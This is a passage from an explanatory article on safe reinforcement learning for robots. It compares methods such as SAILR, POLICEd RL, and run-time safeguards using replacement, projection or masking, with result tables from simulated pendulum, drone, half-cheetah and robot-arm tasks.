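The second claim covers the finished policy without the backup. Its risk is at most the same limit plus $\varepsilon$, which is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one in the modified task. This claim does depend on convergence. Performance may also suffer. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with (discounted) probability 1%, the finished policy may fall short of it by 2 points out of a possible 100, in addition to $\varepsilon$.

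Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO and two Lagrangian methods, one of which also used a learned critic as a filter. In one simulation, a point-shaped robot had to circle quickly without leaving a permitted area. In the other, a running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a height range. On the half-cheetah, SAILR violated this constraint orders of magnitude less often during training than the other methods, and its finished policies performed about as well as CPO's.

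A lack of safety violations during training is weak evidence that the policy itself has become safe. One version of SAILR on the half-cheetah, which used a simple rule based on the predicted height, had none during training, but its policies were consistently unsafe without the backup. The researchers suspect that the rule rejected every action in some states, which would have left the learner no way to avoid the penalty and so no reason to prefer a safe action. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced safe policies.

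### Building the constraint into the policy

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) aims for a hard guarantee without a safeguard at run time. It surrounds the forbidden region with a buffer and trains the policy to push the robot away whenever it is inside the buffer.

Checking a neural network at every point of the buffer would normally be difficult. The method therefore forces the network to be *affine* there, meaning its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. An affine function on a box takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.

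For example, suppose the tip of a robot arm must stay below 1 m, the buffer is the layer from 0.9 to 1 m, and the policy sets the tip's vertical speed. If the policy commands a downward speed of at least 0.1 m/s at every corner of the buffer, it does so everywhere inside. The tip then moves down even if its real speed differs from the command by up to 0.05 m/s. Bouvier and colleagues estimate this kind of error from a simulator, so they don't need the robot's equations, but the guarantee holds only if the estimate is at least as large as the real error.

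They say the method "relies on its convergence to guarantee safety". An untrained policy may push the system the wrong way in the buffer, so the guarantee applies only once training has produced a policy that passes the check. That policy then runs without further safety computation.

The method covers only quantities that the controller can change directly. It works for an arm controlled by speed commands but not for a car approaching a wall, because braking changes the car's speed first and its distance from the wall only as a result. The environment must also be deterministic. In simulated tests on an arm with seven joints, the method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives tested.

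### How do safeguards compare with one another?

In tests published in 2022, Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on pendulum and drone tasks. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times with each correction. For a given task, all the safeguards used the same safe set, so differences in performance came from the corrections.

The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between the methods, since even policies trained without a safeguard had no violations in the final tests. The table shows final test results for the drone with four of the algorithms. "Replacement" means substituting a random safe action. Rewards closer to zero are better.

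| Algorithm | Violation rate, no safeguard | Reward, no safeguard | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 94% | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0% | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | 95% | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| SAC | 96% | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

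No safeguarded version had a safety violation. With DQN, the fifth algorithm, replacement scored −0.05 and projection −0.09. Across all five algorithms, replacement averaged about −0.18 and projection −0.24 without a penalty. Masking did best with TD3, at −0.16, but with continuous PPO it scored −0.43, worse than both other corrections.

Replacement also intervened less. With SAC, it changed 5% of actions, compared with 52% for projection. As with the car, this is because projection uses up the safety margin. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback anyway. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to people who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

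Penalties for corrected actions improved five of the eight results in the table and made two slightly worse. Ordinary training can also end in a safe policy. The unguarded discrete PPO policy matched the best safeguarded version, though the unguarded learners had violations during training. The other three unguarded policies did so badly on the task that their violation rates probably reflect failed training as much as the lack of a safeguard.

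These were small tasks, with two and six state variables, and newer tests make the ranking look less settled. In 2025 tests by Walter and colleagues, whether projection or a form of masking worked better depended on the algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues found ways to repair much of the damage projection does.

### The case for the alternatives

Methods that learn safety from experience don't need an explicit model of the system, which Krasowski and colleagues see as the main advantage of these methods. For some machines, nobody can write down a model that covers everything dangerous or find a fallback that always works, so a safeguard with a hard guarantee isn't an option. If failures do little damage, as in a simulator or with a light, padded robot, a few thousand of them may cost less than hiring the experts needed to verify a safeguard.

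Costs can also describe goals that don't fit into a failure set. A passenger can report that a ride was uncomfortable without being able to say which states the car should have avoided. Other goals are averages, such as limits on a building's energy use or a machine's wear. A constrained MDP suits these goals better than a safeguard, which would have to decide whether each action is acceptable.

The policy itself may also become safer. Experiments by Carr and colleagues showed that a policy that has always had a safeguard can be dangerous without it. Wagener and colleagues note that some safeguards rely on planning that is feasible only during training, so the finished machine would have to operate without them. For such a machine, a policy that has learned to avoid danger is useful even without a proof of safety.

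### Combining the approaches

A learner can have these advantages and keep the safeguard. A fixed safeguard and the system together form an ordinary MDP, so the learner can add a constraint and solve the resulting constrained MDP. For a car, the safeguard could rule out hitting a wall, while the constraint limits hard braking to once in ten trips on average. The car would exceed the braking limit early in training but never hit the wall. However, the limit has to be achievable under the safeguard. Thumm and colleagues tried to limit a robot arm's emergency stops in this way and didn't get a good policy.

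Learned components can also run before the safeguard's hard check. A critic can steer the policy away from actions the safeguard would reject, or suggest better replacements. The guarantee still holds as long as the safeguard checks the final command. A learned component that runs after the check could turn a safe command into an unsafe one.

The table compares the methods in their basic forms. The last row assumes that the safeguard's model covers everything dangerous the system can do.

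| Method | Model required | Safety during training | Type of guarantee | Dependence on convergence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty or early termination | none | none | none | complete | accidents, tuning the penalty |
| Lagrangian method | none | none | average cost within a budget | complete | accidents, unstable training |
| CPO | none | average cost near the budget after each update | approximate bound on average cost | low for the bound, high for performance | heavy computation, slow learning |
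| Recovery RL | none, but needs earlier data | as good as the learned critic | probabilistic, if the critic is accurate | on the critic and recovery policy | collecting data about danger |
| SAILR | backup policy and a risk estimate | risk close to the backup's | bound on discounted failure probability | none with the backup, high without it | a very accurate risk estimate |
| POLICEd RL | simulator and a bound on its nonlinearity | none | hard, for a policy that passes the check | complete | works only for directly controlled quantities |
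| Safeguard with a hard guarantee | model plus a safe set or fallback | from the first step | hard | none | building the model, lost performance if too strict |
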